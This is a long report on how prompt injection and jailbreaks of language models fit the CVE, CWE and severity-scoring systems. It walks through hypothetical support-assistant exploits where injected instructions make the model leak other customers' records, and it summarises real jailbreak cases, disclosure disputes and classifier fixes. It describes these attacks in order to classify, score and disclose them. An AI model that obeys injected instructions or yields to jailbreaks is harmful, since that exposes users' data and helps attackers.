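In variant C, the company has to decide whether the model's susceptibility and the missing check are one vulnerability or two. Under the CVE rules, CNAs should consider whether problems can be fixed independently. These two can be, at least in principle, because the company could add the check without changing the model, or make the model more resistant without changing the tool. That would suggest assigning two CVE IDs.

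However, rule 4.1.10 recommends treating interdependent conditions that cause a vulnerability as one vulnerability. Its example is a buffer overflow that occurs only when an integer overflow occurs. In an integer overflow, a number grows too large for the space that holds it, and in a buffer overflow, a program writes past the end of a block of memory. This looks a lot like variant C, where an outsider can exploit the missing check only when the model follows an injected instruction. A programmer might be able to stop the memory error at either step too, so problems that can be repaired separately can't always count as separate vulnerabilities.

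A reasonable way to reconcile the rules is to ask whether each problem would still matter if the other were fixed. The model's susceptibility would still matter because it could expose other tools even after the company added the check. The missing check would still matter because anyone who took over the assistant by another route could exploit it. On this view the problems are separate, and the company has to decide whether each one is a vulnerability. The missing check clearly is, but the susceptibility is debatable.

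The company will probably assign one CVE ID. It will do so if it treats the two conditions as interdependent, or if it treats them as separate but counts only the missing check as a vulnerability. If it can't tell whether the conditions are independently fixable, rule 4.2.12 recommends a single ID. The company would assign two only if it were confident that the model was vulnerable in its own right.

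For variant B, the company should assign one ID to the assistant if it shipped the broad permission as an insecure default. If it narrows the default to address a vulnerability, other CNAs should accept that the vulnerability existed. The company doesn't have to decide whether the model or the permission was more to blame, because it can name the whole assistant as the affected product and list more than one cause in the record.

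### Separate suppliers

That option isn't available when different companies supply the parts. The table covers the case where the model provider, the tool's supplier and the application developer are each CNAs for their own products.

| Question | Variant A: lookup tool open to the internet | Variant B: assistant may read every account | Variant C: promised check is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is there a vulnerability? | Yes | Probably, if the permission was a default | Yes |
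| Which product should the record name? | Lookup tool | Assistant, or the model if there is no secure way to use it | Lookup tool |
| Who has first refusal? | Tool's supplier | Application developer, or the model provider if the record would name the model | Tool's supplier |
| How many CVE IDs if a hundred applications have the problem? | One, if they share the tool's code | Up to a hundred, or one if there is no secure way to use the model | One, if they share the tool's code |

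The answer is clearer in variant C because the tool and the application have different suppliers. The application developer may notice the leak first, but the missing check is in the tool, so the tool's supplier gets to decide first whether to assign a CVE ID. Every application that includes the same faulty code shares that ID. If a competitor's lookup tool lacks the same check but has different code, it should get its own ID.

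Someone could still ask the model provider for a second ID in variant C. Rule 4.2.15 forbids separate IDs for fully interdependent vulnerabilities, but it wouldn't block this request, because the same model might be open to attack through other tools. The request would still have to be justified on its own merits, and the provider would be the first to judge it.

In variant B the tool's supplier is not at fault, since the tool works as documented. The fault could still lie with the application developer or the model provider. If the retailer itself widened the permission, the application may not have a vulnerability either. The leak might then result in no CVE Record unless someone established that the model was vulnerable.

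### Hosted models and private assistants

Customers often use a model or an assistant as an online service. CNAs can't refuse an ID just because a product runs in the cloud. If every product in a record exists only as a fully hosted service, the record must carry the "exclusively-hosted-service" tag. The tag would suit a record about an assistant that runs only on the developer's own servers, but not one about a model that customers can also download or a lookup tool that retailers install themselves.

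The supplier of a hosted service can often repair it without telling anyone, which makes a public record less likely. CNAs should disclose a vulnerability and assign an ID if it could cause significant harm or if others need to act or assess their risk. Customers may have nothing to do once the application developer has narrowed the assistant's access, so the potential for significant harm might be the only reason to disclose. CNAs must not assign an ID to a flaw they don't intend to disclose, unless it is already public or they expect it to become public. A developer could therefore narrow the assistant's access, or a provider could replace the model, without disclosing the flaw or breaking a mandatory rule.

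Under the CVE rules, CNAs should not assign IDs for products that were never publicly available. It is unclear from the rules whether this excludes an assistant built for one retailer, which nobody else can buy but any of the retailer's customers can write to. A combined exploit can therefore leak real people's records and still have no place in the CVE list because of how the developer sold the product.

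### Is there a secure way to use a model on untrusted text?

The answer to this question determines whether the record for variant B should name the assistant or the model. Rule 4.2.14 applies when one product is vulnerable because it uses the functionality or specification of another:

| Is there a secure way to use the other product? | What the CNA does |
|---|---|
| Yes | Must assign a CVE ID to each known vulnerable implementation |
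| No | Must assign a single CVE ID |
| The CNA is uncertain | Should assign a different CVE ID to each known vulnerable implementation |

SQL injection falls under the first row. Parameterised queries are a secure way to use a database, so each website product that fails to use them for visitors' input gets its own CVE ID. An encryption method that nobody can use safely would fall under the second row and get one ID, no matter how many products relied on it.

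Whether a language model can be used securely depends on what we take its functionality to be. If its function is to produce text in response to text, developers can use it securely by treating its output as untrusted and having ordinary code decide which tool calls to allow. But if its function is to follow the developer's instructions and ignore any in the material it reads, no model tested so far does this reliably, and developers can't fix that with a setting.

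The first reading seems better for variant B as described. Limiting each lookup to the current customer's account is a secure way of using the model for this task, and the assistant's developer didn't do that, so the record should name the assistant.

The answer is less clear for an assistant that must look across accounts to investigate disputed payments. A person could approve every reply, but with thousands of disputes a day this might defeat the assistant's purpose. The rules don't specify how much usefulness a product can lose before a secure way of using the model no longer counts as an option. If a safeguard that makes the product pointless doesn't count, there is no secure way to use a model for this task, and the CNA must assign a single ID.

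It's unclear whether that single ID would cover one model, every model from the same provider or language models in general. Rule 4.2.13 recommends different IDs for products that don't share vulnerable code, which suggests one for each separately trained model. But the rules don't specify whether weights count as code, and a provider might replace the model before the question is settled. The same question has arisen over the Model Context Protocol, a shared convention for connecting models to tools, where people disagree about whether its author or the products built on it are at fault.

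In cases of doubt, rule 4.2.14 favours the model provider. A CNA that is unsure whether there is a secure way to use the model should assign IDs to the individual implementations, as if there were one. It would name the model only if it were confident that no secure way exists. This default makes sense for ordinary libraries, where each careless user can fix their own code. Applied to models, it could produce hundreds of records for separate applications but none for the model they share. It also covers only implementations known to be vulnerable, so someone has to find each one first.

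### When suppliers disagree

Under Rule 4.2.16.6, when an application developer and its upstream supplier are both CNAs, the developer must notify the supplier of any vulnerability it learns of in the supplier's component and let the supplier decide first. This works well for a missing check in the lookup tool. But if the developer blames the model, it has to ask the provider whether the provider's own product is vulnerable. If the provider says no and the attack is not yet public, the developer has to open a dispute. The developer can avoid this delay by calling its own permission the vulnerability, because it can assign the CVE ID for that itself.

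Under rule 4.1.1, other CNAs should also agree when a supplier determines that its product has a vulnerability, but the rules have no similar provision for when a supplier determines that it doesn't. Once the application developer has accepted that its assistant was vulnerable, people have less reason to ask whether the model was too. In a combined exploit, fault may therefore be assigned to whichever supplier is more willing to accept it.

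Rule 4.4.3, by contrast, seems to favor assigning an ID. A CNA that can't reach a clear decision after a good-faith effort should assign one, so that people can at least identify and discuss the "Vulnerability-like" issue. For variant B, this gives an undecided application developer a good reason to publish a record. The rule doesn't apply to a model provider that has firmly decided, as NVIDIA has, that susceptibility to injection is not a vulnerability.

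If the model provider isn't a CNA, the developer has no upstream CNA to defer to. A developer whose scope covers only its own products can't assign an ID to a flaw in the model either, so the request would normally go to a CNA of last resort. According to notes from a July 2026 forum (CVE Program, 2026), Daniel Larson of CISA, the American cybersecurity agency, said such requests are increasingly difficult to route. He was discussing flaws that AI tools find in dependencies and abandoned projects, where it may be unclear which CNA is responsible. The same problem arises when a flaw might belong to either a model or an application.

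Cybersecurity Dive reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had taken on another role in this system, with temporary CNA status for vulnerabilities that their models discover in certain software. Under the CVE Program's *Frontier AI Researcher CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) Pilot*, a lab must not assign an ID if the product's supplier is a CNA. Otherwise, the lab must contact the supplier and can publish a record after 72 hours if no other CNA has done so.

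If a lab's model found the missing check in variant C and the tool's supplier was not a CNA, the lab could write the record for a flaw that attackers reach through a model, perhaps the lab's own. Under the pilot, labs are to consult their Root when scope is ambiguous or disputed, but no rule specifically covers this conflict of interest.

Even when everyone agrees, a CVE Record isn't well suited to showing that a flaw depends on another product. CNAs should explain how related IDs and decisions fit together when useful, and may do so in the record's description. At the July forum, Saeed Abbasi of the security firm Qualys asked for CVE information to include more of the relationships between vulnerabilities that attackers combine. According to the CVE Program's *CVE Board Meeting Minutes* from a 2025 meeting, the record format lacked the fields needed to show how upstream flaws carry over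 to downstream products.

The CVE Program's *CVE Board Meeting Minutes* (2026) for 21 January describe a pilot that would let downstream suppliers add their own product's status to a record about an upstream vulnerability. This could make a record that names a model more useful, because each application developer could state whether its permissions left customers exposed. Buyers would see both the shared cause and the products it affected.

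### The AI Working Group's draft playbook

The rules mention AI only in the ban on deciding by type of technology. The Program has been working on more specific guidance since 2024. Its AI Working Group grew out of a few extra meetings after a conference, according to the Program's notes for 21 August (CVE Program, 2024). Board members pointed out that they were supposed to vote on new working groups, and asked for a charter.

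By January 2025 the group was trying to define the Program's position on CVE IDs for AI-related vulnerabilities, and it surveyed members about specific cases in which they would assign one. The *CVE Board Meeting Notes* (2025) for 22 January report "surprisingly mixed results" but give no figures. The *CNA Rules* page of VulDB, a vulnerability database, says the rules provide a clear definition of what counts as a vulnerability. The survey suggests, however, that people who work with the definition find it less clear when AI is involved.

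The group was also trying to distinguish terms such as model, system, architecture and parameters. These distinctions affect how combined exploits are treated, because a vulnerability has to be in a product. A bad combination of model and permissions falls within the product if that product is the whole AI system, but if the model and the application are separate products, each supplier can blame the other.

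The guidance was a playbook for sorting reports and assigning IDs. In April 2025 the CVE Program (2025) expected the group to review a first draft on 12 May, but the CVE Program's *CVE Board Meeting Minutes* (2025) from a later meeting gave 7 July as the date for the first draft. The group presented a draft to the Board on 1 October. The playbook was meant for organisations releasing products containing AI, and covered both prompt injection and deserialization bugs, in which a program runs harmful code while loading a file such as a saved model.

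According to the CVE Program's October minutes, the group emphasised that most issues arise in applications of AI models rather than in the models themselves. The minutes don't include a count or a test for telling the two apart. Earlier in 2025 the group compiled a sample of existing AI-related CVEs. If its conclusion rested on that sample, it partly reflects which reports CNAs were willing to accept. Even if the conclusion is true of most issues, it doesn't settle variant B, where the application is unsafe only because the model can't be trusted to ignore a customer's instructions.

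The Board wanted the playbook to distinguish more precisely between vulnerabilities, weaknesses and exploits, but had not decided whether to publish it as a white paper or a blog post. Participants also supported adding case studies to the CVE website. These might help more than another definition, since survey respondents did not agree on the specific cases they were asked about.

It is unclear whether the Program ever published the playbook. The July 2026 forum was about using AI to find vulnerabilities, and neither its notes nor its list of follow-up actions mentions the playbook. The August 2026 rules don't list it among the other documents that CNAs may need to consult, and none of their listed changes since 2025 are specific to AI. Under rule 4.4.4, the Program must consider updating its guidance if a consensus develops about a "Vulnerability-like" issue.

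## Are jailbreaks bugs?

Jailbreaking a chatbot that has no tools is the simplest test of whether a model can be vulnerable by itself, because there is no broad permission or missing check in the surrounding software to blame instead. In a jailbreak, someone words a request so that the model produces text its provider tried to prevent, such as help with a cyberattack.

The four main arguments against calling a jailbreak a bug are that it need not harm anyone else's data or systems, the model computes exactly as trained, nobody can issue a discrete patch, and what a model may say is a matter of policy. The arguments for calling it a bug are that a provider's safeguards closely resemble an explicit security policy, researchers can reproduce bypasses, providers can at least partly repair them, and some bypasses enable serious harm.

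### Whose security does a jailbreak harm?

The CVE Program's definition of a vulnerability requires harm to confidentiality, integrity or availability. A user who gets forbidden text out of a chatbot hasn't read anyone's records, changed their files or taken their service offline, so this kind of jailbreak doesn't obviously qualify. The user is also the attacker, so nobody using the product needs protection from the jailbreak.

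The harm a jailbreak does to people who don't use the product could still be far worse than a leaked record. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, cite reports that the terrorist group Boko Haram trains members in jailbreaking to get help with troubleshooting weapons and planning attacks. They add that Russian cybercriminals have already used jailbreaks.

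These are good reasons to track jailbreaks, but weaker reasons to give them CVE IDs. People who run a product use CVE Records to learn that they may need to update it. The victims of a malware attack usually don't run the model that helped write the malware, so a record wouldn't help them. If the model is a hosted service, only the provider can change it. If the attacker has downloaded the weights, they have no reason to install a safer version. This is probably the best argument for keeping jailbreaks of plain chatbots out of the CVE list, and it applies however severe the jailbreak is.

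### Is it only a matter of policy?

Claude Fable 5 and the less restricted Claude Mythos 5, the subjects of Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), are the same model under two sets of rules. Exploit code that results from a jailbreak of Fable could therefore be normal output from Mythos. If Anthropic relaxed Fable's rules, the supposed bug would disappear without any change to the model's weights.

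Access control works the same way, though. Opening a customer's record is routine for an administrator and a breach for a stranger, and nobody dismisses a missing permission check as a mere matter of policy. The CVE definition covers violations of "an explicit or implicit security policy", and some providers' rules are now quite explicit. In July 2026 Anthropic published a list of what it wants Fable 5's cybersecurity classifiers to block:

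| Category | Examples | Intended treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware, malware development, sabotage of power or water systems | Block everything |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, exploit development, finding flaws that other widely available models can't find | Block until Anthropic can better limit access to known good actors |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other tools already find | Allow many requests, but block a large fraction as a safety margin |
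| Benign use | Secure coding, installing patches, analysing logs | Allow, and treat blocks as probable false positives |

A researcher can check a bypass against this list to see whether it broke a published rule. Anthropic also rules some things out, including leaks of the system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer gives a model. It doesn't try to stop Claude from revealing them, and it publishes its own system prompts.

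However, the list is weaker than the tool supplier's promise in variant C. It describes what Anthropic intends the classifiers to do, and the company warned when it launched Fable 5 that some jailbreaks would succeed. A provider could also cite the CVE rule that getting past an imperfect detection technique is not normally a vulnerability.

NVIDIA's argument that the model computes as trained is less persuasive, because every faulty program executes as written, including the lookup tool in variant C. NVIDIA could more plausibly argue that nobody can point to the place in the weights that allows a jailbreak, whereas a programmer can point to where the tool's comparison is missing, although this difference matters mainly for repair.

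### Can a provider fix one?

Google doesn't think disclosure programmes are the right way to handle jailbreaks, because fixing jailbreaks "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts". Barton-Cooper and Gleave quote this and disagree, pointing to methods that let a provider block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing a few examples.

Jailbreaks may also be impossible to fix completely. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* describes a June 2026 proof by Apostol Vassilev, a scientist at the American standards agency NIST. The proof extends Gödel's incompleteness theorems to show that no finite set of guardrails can withstand every adversarial prompt. But it doesn't establish how long an attacker would need to find a bypass or how much harm the bypass would allow, and providers can influence both.

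Developers' success at preventing jailbreaks varies a lot. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the safety non-profit FAR.AI, reports the cost of reliably jailbreaking four models into helping with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. Under identical conditions, testers broke Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro for less than $300 each but did not break Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. FAR.AI's proposed minimum standard uses only defences that developers already run in production, so the makers of the weaker models could improve them without inventing new defences. Among more recent models on Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a single jailbreak attempt seeking help with chemical weapons had a 1.4% chance of breaking GPT-6.2 Astra and a 5.7% chance of breaking Gemini 4 Neon.

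A model that resists jailbreaks in one test may still be jailbroken later. Barton-Cooper and FAR.AI chief executive Gleave mention a universal jailbreak, one that works across a wide variety of harmful requests, that got GPT-5.6 Sol to help with cyberattacks. Providers can therefore block particular jailbreaks and make new ones harder to find, but they can't yet eliminate the whole class.

### CERT/CC's note on two jailbreaks

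At least one security organisation has handled jailbreaks much like software flaws. The CERT Coordination Center, which has coordinated the disclosure of vulnerabilities between researchers and vendors since 1988, published *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks* (VU#667211) on 25 April 2025. One jailbreak uses fictional framing, and the other exploits a model's willingness to discuss how it should not reply.

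CERT/CC gave each technique its own sub-number, as if it were a separate vulnerability. It identified the harm as the bypass of safety guardrails, and inferred a "systemic weakness" because nearly identical wording worked on many services. It listed ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot, DeepSeek, Gemini, Grok and Mistral's service as affected by both techniques, and Meta AI as affected only by the fictional framing. It considered the jailbreaks low in severity on their own, but thought their reach across services raised the risk.

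DeepSeek is the only vendor with a statement in the note. It said that the "internal parameters" and "system prompt" in the example were hallucinations, so no information had leaked. It called the finding a traditional jailbreak rather than "an architectural-level vulnerability", and promised to keep improving its protections. CERT/CC recorded DeepSeek as "Not Affected" by the first technique, although it listed DeepSeek's service among those affected in the same note. DeepSeek didn't deny in its statement that the bypass worked, so the two entries are compatible if a vendor counts as affected only when its product has a vulnerability.

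CERT/CC had no statement from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Mistral, OpenAI or X, and recorded their status as unknown. It had notified most of them on 6 March, about seven weeks before publication. Microsoft has no vendor entry, even though Copilot is listed among the affected services. Elsewhere in the note, CERT/CC says that various affected vendors had provided statements and altered their services, which is hard to reconcile with the individual entries. Some vendors may have made changes without giving CERT/CC a statement to publish.

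The note lists no CVE IDs for either jailbreak. A CNA assigning them would have had trouble deciding how many to use. The CVE rules recommend different IDs for products that don't share vulnerable code, so one sentence of English could have needed eight IDs. The breadth of the jailbreaks also supports both sides of the debate. It shows that the failure is real and repeatable, but NVIDIA would say that an attack that works on nearly every model gives users no reason to look for a fix in one of them.

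### The shutdown of Claude Fable 5

In June 2026 a jailbreak led the US government to force a widely used model offline. Anthropic had released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) summarises media reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, raised concerns with senior officials two days after the release. Amazon researchers had used a series of prompts to get restricted information about cyberattacks from the model. According to *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the American think tank CNAS, officials also received reports of jailbreaks by researchers at several other companies.

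On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to bar foreign nationals from both models. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality immediately, so it suspended access for everyone.

The two sides gave different accounts. David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, said the administration had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model, and Amodei refused. A source familiar with Anthropic told Nolan that the company had 90 minutes to pull the model and had received no earlier warning of a national security threat. Semafor reported that the government suspected a Chinese-linked group had used the jailbreak, but Semafor did not know what evidence the government had. Anthropic said officials never raised Chinese access with the company.

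In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic argued that the jailbreak was narrow. It amounted to asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix the flaws, and it had turned up a few minor, already known vulnerabilities. Anthropic thought that if everyone had to recall models over jailbreaks like this, it would "essentially halt all new model deployments".

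The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. By then Anthropic had tested other models on the same material, and Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 could find the same vulnerabilities. In one case Fable had also written code to demonstrate an exploit, and every model Anthropic tested could do that too, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5.

Anthropic nevertheless trained a new classifier, which it says blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. The work took less than three weeks, so a provider can repair a specific jailbreak quickly when it has to. However, the classifier also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. Adding a missing permission check doesn't have this drawback, because it doesn't inconvenience anyone who has a right to the record.

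Nobody in this dispute denied that the technique worked, but they disagreed about how much it mattered. Anthropic looked at what the jailbreak had produced. An administration official told Axios that other models didn't pose the same risk because they were less capable than Mythos, which suggests that the government was more worried about what a jailbreak of Fable might produce next. Anthropic's tests are good evidence that the reported outputs added little, but they can't rule out a more harmful variant.

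### Anthropic's severity scale

Anthropic responded by drafting a shared way to grade jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* (2026) reported that it would focus on a jailbreak's outcomes and impact instead of simply whether one is possible. The draft, called the Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale, has four axes:

| Axis | What it measures | What scores low | What scores high |
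|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond tools they already have | Results that existing tools or weaker models can match | Expert-level output, or a large speed-up for experts, with severe consequences |
| Breadth of capability gain | How many kinds of attack the same technique helps with | A technique that works on a single vulnerability | A technique that works for many targets and tasks |
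| Ease of weaponization | How much effort it takes to turn a known technique into a working attack | Skilled prompting and many retries | Success on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | How easily an attacker can obtain the technique | Months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter who keeps it confidential | A technique that is already public |

Capability gain concerns the attacker's skill at hacking, while ease of weaponization concerns skill at prompting. One jailbreak might give even an expert hacker valuable help but require great skill at prompting. Another might work on the first try but help only novices. Unreliable output also lowers capability gain, because the attacker needs expertise to pick out the results that work.

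If capability gain is zero, the scoring stops and the jailbreak is rated CJS-0 (informational). Otherwise the grader adds the four scores to get an initial level, up to CJS-4 (critical). Anthropic intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below it. The grader may raise the initial level but can't lower it. For example, the grader may raise it if a single output is dangerous enough by itself, such as a critical new flaw in widely used software, or if the jailbreak combines with other open findings to create a materially worse risk.

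Under Anthropic's approach, a grader may also raise the severity level if no repair is likely soon. NVIDIA reasons in almost the opposite way, treating the lack of a discrete fix as a reason against calling a problem a vulnerability. Anthropic's approach makes more sense for a severity scale, since a problem that will persist is worse for the people exposed to it.

The scale also differs from fault because the grade depends on what other tools are available. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a famous software vulnerability. A jailbreak that got a model to find Log4Shell in December 2021, when Anthropic assumes no other tool could, would have been serious. One that did the same today would be CJS-0 because every scanner now detects the flaw, even though the model's behaviour would be the same. The missing check in variant C, however, is just as much of a mistake if every competing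 tool lacks the check too.

Amazon's finding would probably also be rated CJS-0, based on Anthropic's evidence that weaker models could produce the same results. Outsiders may reasonably want someone other than Anthropic to do that scoring. Measuring severity against weaker models also creates an awkward incentive, because if one company's poor safeguards make a dangerous capability available to everyone, jailbreaks of its competitors' models will seem less severe.

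### Scoring jailbreaks like software flaws

Security teams already have a standard for grading software flaws, the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS). It scores each flaw from 0 to 10, based on factors such as how an attacker reaches it and how it affects confidentiality, integrity and availability.

An early test suggested that vulnerability scoring systems such as CVSS don't work well for attacks on language models. In *On the Validity of Traditional Vulnerability Scoring Systems for Adversarial Attacks*, Mansour Bahar and Wazan (2024) collected 56 published attacks, eight from each of seven types, including jailbreaks, prompt injection, poisoning and the theft of a model's contents. Three AI systems scored each attack under CVSS and three other schemes, and the researchers averaged the results and reviewed the reasoning. Scores barely varied between attacks, especially on factors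 with a fixed set of values. More general factors distinguished the attacks better. The researchers had suspected a poor fit from the start because they thought that jailbreaks "cannot easily be classified as technical vulnerabilities". After the test, they called for more flexible metrics designed for language models.

The method probably accounts for some of this uniformity, because averaging three scorers and rounding to the nearest unit removes variation that individual scorers might have found. The researchers checked their approach against nine CVEs with existing scores, and it reproduced the CVSS values exactly for seven. For SSVC, which produces a decision rather than a number, it matched only one of the nine, which they attribute mainly to changes since the original assessments. A check on nine ordinary software flaws is also weak evidence of how well the same AI systems score jailbreaks.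 The low variation is still plausible, because CVSS measures damage to a computer system and a jailbreak may not cause any.

Newer schemes therefore use different criteria. OWASP is developing the AI Vulnerability Scoring System, which had reached version 0.8 by the summer of 2026. It covers jailbreaks as well as problems such as poisoned data and misaligned agents, and focuses first on the risks of agents. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, November 2026) reported that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, had proposed a CVSS-style rating for jailbreaks. Its criteria are capability gains, scope and ease of deployment, which closely resemble three of Anthropic's axes.

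Resilient Cyber's author, a founding member of the OWASP project, would prefer an independent organisation to own the standard and considers OWASP the most natural choice. He has an interest in that outcome, but he is right that AI companies will have a credibility problem if they maintain the scale used to grade their own failures. He also warns against relying on any single score. CISA has replaced CVSS scores with SSVC for setting federal agencies' repair deadlines, because CVSS ignores factors such as whether attackers are exploiting a flaw and whether they can reach it.

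### Reporting a jailbreak

Even a good severity scale helps little if researchers can't report jailbreaks to the right people. Many vendors don't accept such reports, and Barton-Cooper and Gleave object to the conditions that others set. Bounty programmes for jailbreaks involving chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons require researchers to sign non-disclosure agreements, which may stop them from warning another company whose model has the same problem. The companies also grade the reports themselves, often against rubrics that outsiders can't read, even though admitting a successful universal jailbreak is embarrassing for them.

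Barton-Cooper says he emailed xAI in October 2025 to report a universal jailbreak, with redacted evidence of step-by-step guidance on a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply. He and Gleave suggest that fear of lawsuits may encourage such silence, because a company that documents a risk gives future plaintiffs evidence that it knew. If so, a company's refusal to call something a vulnerability may reflect its legal position more than the model's behavior.

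Anthropic's channel for Fable 5 is an exception. Quartz (2026) reported that researchers would be able to submit potential cyber jailbreaks through the bug bounty platform HackerOne. Anyone can submit one without a non-disclosure agreement and can tell other affected vendors, though Anthropic doesn't pay for these reports. Barton-Cooper and Gleave suspect that pressure from the shutdown made this channel more open, since Anthropic's programme for the weapons categories is still restricted.

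They want companies to take four steps now:

- Limit non-disclosure agreements to full prompts and harmful outputs, so that researchers can describe their work in general terms after a fix or a set period, and can tell governments and other affected companies at any time.
- Publish the rubric for severity, ideally with an appeal to an independent expert.
- Accept reports all year and for every serious type of harm.
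- Share data on jailbreaks and repairs with other companies.

Later, an independent clearinghouse would take in reports, grade them, notify every affected company and the relevant governments at once, and allow a limited time for repairs before publication. It would also pay researchers and publish statistics on how often jailbreaks occur and how long companies take to fix them.

A clearinghouse would suit jailbreaks better than the CVE process does. Nobody would need to decide which product a jailbreak belongs to before warning all the companies involved. Keeping the full prompts confidential also makes sense when variants may still work after a repair blocks one technique. Part of the system already exists. In July 2026, university researchers released FLARE-AI, a tool that sends reports into CERT/CC's process. But when CERT/CC notified companies about the two jailbreaks in 2025, it could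 publish a statement from only one company. A clearinghouse would have the same problem unless companies agreed to take part or a law required them to.

### When a jailbreak becomes part of a combined exploit

Suppose a customer jailbreaks the retailer's support assistant. The wording that works is the same each time, but the result depends on what the application developer has connected:

| What the model can do | What the attacker gets | Is there a vulnerability in the CVE sense? |
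|---|---|---|
| Write text only | Forbidden text | Probably not |
| Look up the current customer's record | Forbidden text and their own record | Probably not |
| Look up any customer's record | Somebody else's record | Probably, in the assistant, if the broad permission was a default |
| Run code on a server that fails to keep customers' files apart | Other customers' files | Yes, in the missing separation |

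The last two rows are combined exploits, and the developer could remove the unsafe permission or the flaw without changing the model. Someone who thinks jailbreaks are never bugs can therefore still accept a CVE ID for the assistant. The victim in these rows is another customer, so the objection that only the attacker is affected no longer applies.

Anthropic's scale could miss these cases. It measures help with offensive cyber tasks, but fetching a neighbour's order history through a tool the assistant already has requires no hacking expertise. A grader might reasonably give that jailbreak a capability gain of zero, which would make it CJS-0. The scale has a provision for jailbreaks that combine with other open findings, but it might not apply, because nobody may have reported a permission that works as documented. Resilient Cyber similarly argues that the framework needs to consider which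 systems a jailbroken model can reach, what data it can see and what it can do without approval. Providers often don't know these things about their customers' products, so the application developer would have to adjust the score. Resilient Cyber expects most organisations not to do so, as happened with CVSS.

Giving a model tools doesn't always create a combined exploit. Someone might run a coding agent on their own computer, jailbreak it, and have it break into a stranger's server. The agent has only the permissions its owner gave it, and these don't expose any of the developer's other customers. The attack succeeds because of a flaw in the server's software, so a CVE Record should name that software, just as it would if the attacker had found the flaw with an ordinary scanner.

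## What do CWE, MITRE ATLAS and AVID record about the cause?

A CVE Record names the product that has to change, but whoever repairs it also needs to know what kind of mistake to look for. Records usually give this as a label from the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), MITRE's list of types of mistake. MITRE also runs ATLAS, a catalogue of what attackers do to AI systems. The AI Vulnerability Database (AVID), which belongs to a separate non-profit, collects failures of AI systems, including those that involve no attacker. All three could have an entry for the same combined exploit, but only CWE is meant to name the cause.

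### CWE-1427 and how a product builds its prompts

MITRE's *CWE-1427* covers products that build prompts from outside data in a way that "causes the LLM to fail to distinguish" the user's input from the developer's directives. This wording attributes the mistake to the software that assembles the prompt, even though the failure happens inside the model.

MITRE's first example is a small program that asks a chatbot to explain the difference between two CWE entries. The program pastes whatever the user types into the prompt, so the user can add an instruction. MITRE suggests checking that each input is a well-formed entry number before it goes into the prompt. This check fixes the problem completely, but only because the input has a fixed format. The retailer's support assistant can't use this kind of check, because customers write in ordinary sentences.

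MITRE nevertheless rates cleaning the input as highly effective, and building prompts that separate the user's text from the developer's as moderately effective. David C's objection to lists of bad phrases suggests the first rating is too high for free text. In a second example, an agent has a secret token in its system prompt. MITRE first tells the agent never to repeat the token, which it says significantly reduces the risk, and then suggests keeping secrets out of the prompt by design. Only the second change would still work if the model obeyed an attacker.

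Either the application developer or the model provider can introduce the weakness that CWE-1427 describes. MITRE lists several stages at which this can happen, including designing the application, configuring it and connecting it to a model. Another is training that fails to account for malicious inputs, and training is normally the model provider's job. According to MITRE's *News & Events* (2026), version 5.0 of CWE, released on 28 October, can mark stages of development that are specific to AI. CWE-1427 now ties the last of these causes to training. The label could therefore apply to a model, and a reader who sees only the label can't tell whether the developer or the provider made the mistake.

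### When another label fits better

MITRE asks anyone who uses CWE-1427 to make sure that the mistake really lies in how the product generated the prompt. It says a different label might be needed in three situations:

- The main problem is that sensitive information ended up where it shouldn't have.
- The prompt came from a third-party source that the product should not have trusted, as may happen with indirect prompt injection.
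- Someone jailbroke the model.

MITRE doesn't say which labels to use instead. It lists "prompt injection" as an alternative term for CWE-1427, but describes it as a name for an attack, which may succeed "due to this weakness or other weaknesses". An attacker's use of prompt injection is therefore not enough to justify assigning CWE-1427.

This warning could rule out many combined exploits, which often start with an indirect injection. The rest of the entry is less strict. MITRE also tells developers to treat any outside source that may contain untrusted data as potentially malicious. This advice seems to cover the same cases that MITRE later says may belong elsewhere.

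People who label CVE Records don't seem to read the warning strictly either. CIRCL, Luxembourg's computer incident response centre, reproduces the entry on its page *Improper Neutralization of Input Used for LLM Prompting* and lists the CVE Records that cite it, which numbered 29 in November 2026. One concerns Vibe-Trading, an agent that would run commands as the computer's most privileged user if an attacker planted instructions in a document or web page. Its title describes this as indirect prompt injection, and its only label is CWE-1427. VulDB was more careful with a record for the program DeepSeek-Reasonix, adding a second label, CWE-349, for accepting untrusted data along with trusted data. That label is a good candidate for what MITRE had in mind.

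The label does fit some records well. A component of Vikunja, a task manager, copied project titles word for word into the instructions that a coding agent treats as authoritative. Anyone who could edit a project could therefore write instructions for a colleague's agent. To resist such instructions, the model would have had to distrust text that the application had presented as trusted, so it is reasonable to blame the way the application built the prompt.

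### CWE-1426 and unchecked output

MITRE's *CWE-1426* covers products that use a generative model, whose output cannot be directly controlled, without adequately checking that the output complies with the intended security, content or privacy policy. MITRE warns that developers may overestimate how well input filters and the model's training work. Its first recommendation is to run the model without special privileges, because the model's output cannot be trusted.

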